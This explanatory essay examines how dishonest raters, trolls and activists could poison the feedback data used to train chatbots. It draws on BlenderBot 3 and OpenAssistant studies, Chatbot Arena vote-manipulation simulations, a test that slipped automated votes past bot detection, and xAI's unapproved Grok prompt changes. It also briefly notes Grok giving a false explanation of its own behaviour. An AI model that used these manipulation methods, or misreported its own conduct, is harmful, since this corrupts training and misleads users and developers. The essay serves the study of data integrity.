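Raters who let a chatbot choose their labels may also shift a model's politics more than a lone activist could, without anyone intending it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 raters use the same chatbot to choose between answers about immigration. If the chatbot leans one way, the labels from all 500 lean that way too, whereas a lone activist controls only one rater's labels. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

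### Trolls among BlenderBot 3's users

Public chatbots show how unpaid users give feedback when, unlike paid raters, they have nothing to lose by misbehaving. In August 2022 Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on an open website for adults in the United States. Users could give any of its messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "rude". Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) acknowledges that some users would be malicious and proposes to filter the data based on each user's overall behaviour.

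In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge messages that users had sent to a chatbot. The crowdworkers considered 31% of the messages poor, and 42% of the poor ones rude or inappropriate (about 13% of all messages). These figures describe how people talked to the chatbot, not how many lied when they rated it.

A follow-up by Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, addresses that question more directly. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 of 228,000 conversations (26%) met this test. Crowdworkers then judged chatbot messages that users had already rated, so the researchers could compare the two sets of ratings.

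| Chatbot messages | Crowdworkers called good, standard conversations | Crowdworkers called good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User gave no feedback | 85% | 77% |
| User liked | 92% | 81% |
| User marked as off topic | 39% | 36% |
| User marked as inappropriate | 44% | 50% |

The messages that adversarial users liked were slightly better than the ones they ignored. If these users had mostly lied, the liked messages would have been worse. Their complaints that a message was off topic were about as accurate as other people's. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from these conversations was genuine, although likes, and complaints that a message was inappropriate, were somewhat less reliable. People who insult a chatbot often still rate it honestly, and the same could be true of paid raters who dislike AI, such as Lindsay, the graphic designer who hated generative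 AI but took the work to pay her rent.

Nobody knew which real users were trolls, so Ju and colleagues also built an artificial test in which they did know. They divided about 200 messages among simulated users, roughly ten each, and made half of the users trolls. They then trained a classifier on the users' labels to tell safe messages from abusive ones. To try to filter out the trolls, they trained several classifiers, each on part of the data, and used each one to predict the labels it hadn't seen. They first discarded all labels from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then any remaining labels that disagreed.

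| What half of the users did | Classifier's error without the filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled honestly, like the other half | 4% | 5% |
| Recorded the opposite label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% |
| Labelled at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% |
| Marked every message as safe | 21% | 10% |
| Submitted only subtly abusive messages, marked as safe | 21% | 28% |

Opposite labels did far more damage than random ones, so Cox's contractor probably did more harm by choosing the worst answer than by clicking without reading. The filter helped a great deal against both, but when trolls recorded opposite labels, nearly half of what it removed wasn't false.

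The last row should most worry a company concerned about activists, because these trolls picked their material, chose hard cases and always pushed in one direction. Against them, none of the filters the researchers tried improved on ordinary training, and this one made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because messages of that type lacked honest labels on which to base the predictions. An activist who supplies most of the labels on a narrow topic would benefit from the same gap. On a contested topic with plenty of honest labels, the filter has a different weakness, because honest raters also disagree with the predictions.

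Making half the users trolls is a stress test, far beyond anything likely in paid work. Filtering out unreliable users made much less difference on the real BlenderBot 3 data, raising the accuracy of a reward model trained on the public's reactions from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, with about 23,000 labels against the public's 94,000. Annotators had also labelled the test examples, which favoured this model, but the gap is large enough to give a company good reason to trust paid labels more, and a dishonest paid rater would benefit from that trust.

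### Volunteers and public votes

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, relied on volunteers instead of paid raters. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people wrote, labelled and ranked messages in 35 languages. If several volunteers flagged a message as spam, the system removed it automatically. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and down-votes their contributions received, and they could delete everything a user had written.

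Volunteers and moderators removed 3,422 of the 74,781 messages in a sample, or 4.6%. These included messages with bad grammar or wrong facts, and others that disappeared only because they replied to a deleted message, so the figure doesn't measure the share of trolls. An automatic detector gave the deleted messages low toxicity scores on average, though higher than those of the messages that stayed.

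The Trollboard would find someone who annoyed other volunteers, but it would be much less use against a patient activist who wrote polite, accurate answers on most subjects and slanted ones on a single subject. Such a person might have collected enough points to rank among the project's leading contributors, which would have mattered because a small number of very active users supplied a large part of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that those users' values are probably over-represented, but they are describing enthusiasm and report no political manipulation. They also published the dataset, including messages filtered out as spam, so outsiders can look for a slant in it, which they can't do with a company's private labels.

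Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a widely watched ranking of models, which gives developers a commercial reason to cheat. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many false votes it would take to change the ranking, using simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a leading model by one place generally took fewer than 1,000 false votes, and raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127.

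The false votes were under 0.2% of all votes, but they equalled about 6.6% of the 47,703 votes involving the fifth-ranked model. A model's position depends mostly on the comparisons it appears in, so the 0.2% figure makes the ranking look more fragile than it is. An activist rater's share of all labels can likewise differ from their share of the labels on one topic. Because the site chooses which models appear, the attacker would also have had to start about 206,000 conversations, or 66 for every useful vote. A rater who wanted to misreport on immigration would similarly have to wait for a question about it.

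Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the effects of careless and dishonest voters by changing some of 55,000 real votes. Making 10% of the votes random, as careless voters might, moved the three models they followed in no consistent direction. One rose five places, another fell five and the third stayed where it was. When they instead gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, all three models rose by at least four places. All three had fairly few votes, which made their rankings easier to change.

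Four computer science students also judged answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and as much time as they liked. Their agreement was poor, never rising above 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful people disagree this much, disagreement can't identify dishonest raters.

According to the 2025 study, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. This is limited evidence that none took place, because manipulation could go undetected. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the live site's defences, which already included bot detection and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. They recorded every vote as a tie to avoid distorting the results. The site later began adding logins. In simulations, a check for odd voting patterns caught crude attackers but missed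 those who otherwise voted like everyone else.

These public settings are a poor guide to how many paid raters lie. A company knows who supplied each paid label, assigns the tasks and can stop paying a rater. Someone who only wants to abuse a chatbot for fun has no reason to pass a background check. The people who do get hired, however, face fewer competing labels on each question than a Chatbot Arena voter does, and the company relies on their judgement.

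### Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

Employees can sometimes change parts of a chatbot that raters don't work on, such as its system prompt. In 2025, xAI twice blamed strange or slanted behaviour by Grok on changes that it said it hadn't approved.

In February, users found that someone had told Grok to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Musk Watch. Grok had previously named Musk as the main spreader of misinformation on his social network X. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help".

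In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false conspiracy theory that people there are systematically killing white citizens. This time xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". Grok's replies included the claim that xAI's engineers had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, but chatbots often generate false explanations for their behaviour, so this is weak evidence.

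xAI's own explanations deserve some suspicion as well. The February instruction protected the company's owner, and the May one concerned a subject he often raises. A company in that position would rather blame an employee than admit to a policy. Even if Babuschkin's account is accurate, it describes someone trying to spare the company embarrassment. Neither incident is a proven case of an employee secretly promoting a cause.

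These cases show that an instruction can do much more than a label. Suppose 500 raters each label one comparison about immigration, 52% of honest raters prefer answer A, and the model starts out equally likely to give A or B. Under the formula for ideal training, with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model would give A about 69.0% of the time. If one of the 500 raters is an activist for B, this falls to 68.1%. The activist changes about one answer in a hundred, on one kind of question, and only after the company has trained and released the model.

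The May change put South African politics into unrelated conversations. It needed no retraining, and there were no honest labels to dilute it. An xAI tutor, even one who followed the company's written advice to watch for "woke ideology", would have had to supply an enormous number of labels to produce a similar effect.

An instruction is also easy to notice and remove. Users found the February one that same month, and the effects of the May one were visible in public replies. A slanted label stays in the dataset, and a company that deletes it may still have to retrain the model to undo its effect. The employees had far more influence than a rater, but much less chance of hiding what they did.

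People can try to influence a model's training openly, without becoming raters. In June 2025 Musk publicly asked X users to send him "divisive facts" for training Grok, and anyone with a cause could reply. Campaigners similarly already edit public text that models learn from.

### The lack of a political case

None of these accounts documents a rater who gave false labels to advance a political or religious cause. Cox's contractor may have had an ethical cause, if their guilt was about AI itself. The absence of a political case is some evidence that such raters are uncommon, but there are good reasons why a case might never become public.

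Contracts are one reason few cases are known. Cox's sources needed anonymity because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. Weak detection is probably a bigger reason. A company that noticed a rater's odd labels could remove them for poor quality without ever learning the motive, and the rater might get a letter as vague as the one about "authenticity". Companies also have little to gain from disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment even on contractors dismissed for using AI, a much less embarrassing subject than political sabotage.

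People do confess, however, as when contractors admitted to Cox that they had cheated or sabotaged the work. The saboteur could hardly have expected a reward for saying so. xAI also had good reason to publicise a politically motivated rater if it found one, because it spent much of 2024 and 2025 explaining why Grok kept giving answers that Musk considered left-wing. Musk blamed the internet, and Babuschkin said in December 2024 that the main cause was biased ChatGPT responses in the training data. In Musk Watch's account, neither of them blamed a tutor, which is weak evidence that xAI hadn't caught a left-wing tutor slanting labels.

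How much the silence shows depends on how likely any one activist is to be exposed or to confess. If each has a chance $c$ of becoming publicly known, independently of the others, the chance that all $N$ of them stay hidden is

$$(1-c)^N.$$

| Activist raters | All stay hidden if $c$ = 1% | All stay hidden if $c$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Practically never | 5% |

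If each activist had a 1% chance of being exposed, silence would be unsurprising with 30 activists and quite surprising with 300. The real chance of exposure, $c$, is unknown, but it must be much higher for members of an organised group than for a rater who skews five labels on abortion and never mentions it. The silence is therefore decent evidence against large campaigns but almost no evidence against occasional cheating by individuals.

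An anonymous survey could give a better estimate of how many raters misreport than waiting for confessions. Each rater would privately toss a coin, answer "yes" on heads, and on tails say truthfully whether they had ever slanted a label for a cause. A "yes" would incriminate nobody, but if 52% of raters gave that answer, about 4% had probably done it. Even with 10,000 honest respondents, the estimate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the survey could reveal a common habit but could not detect ten committed activists.
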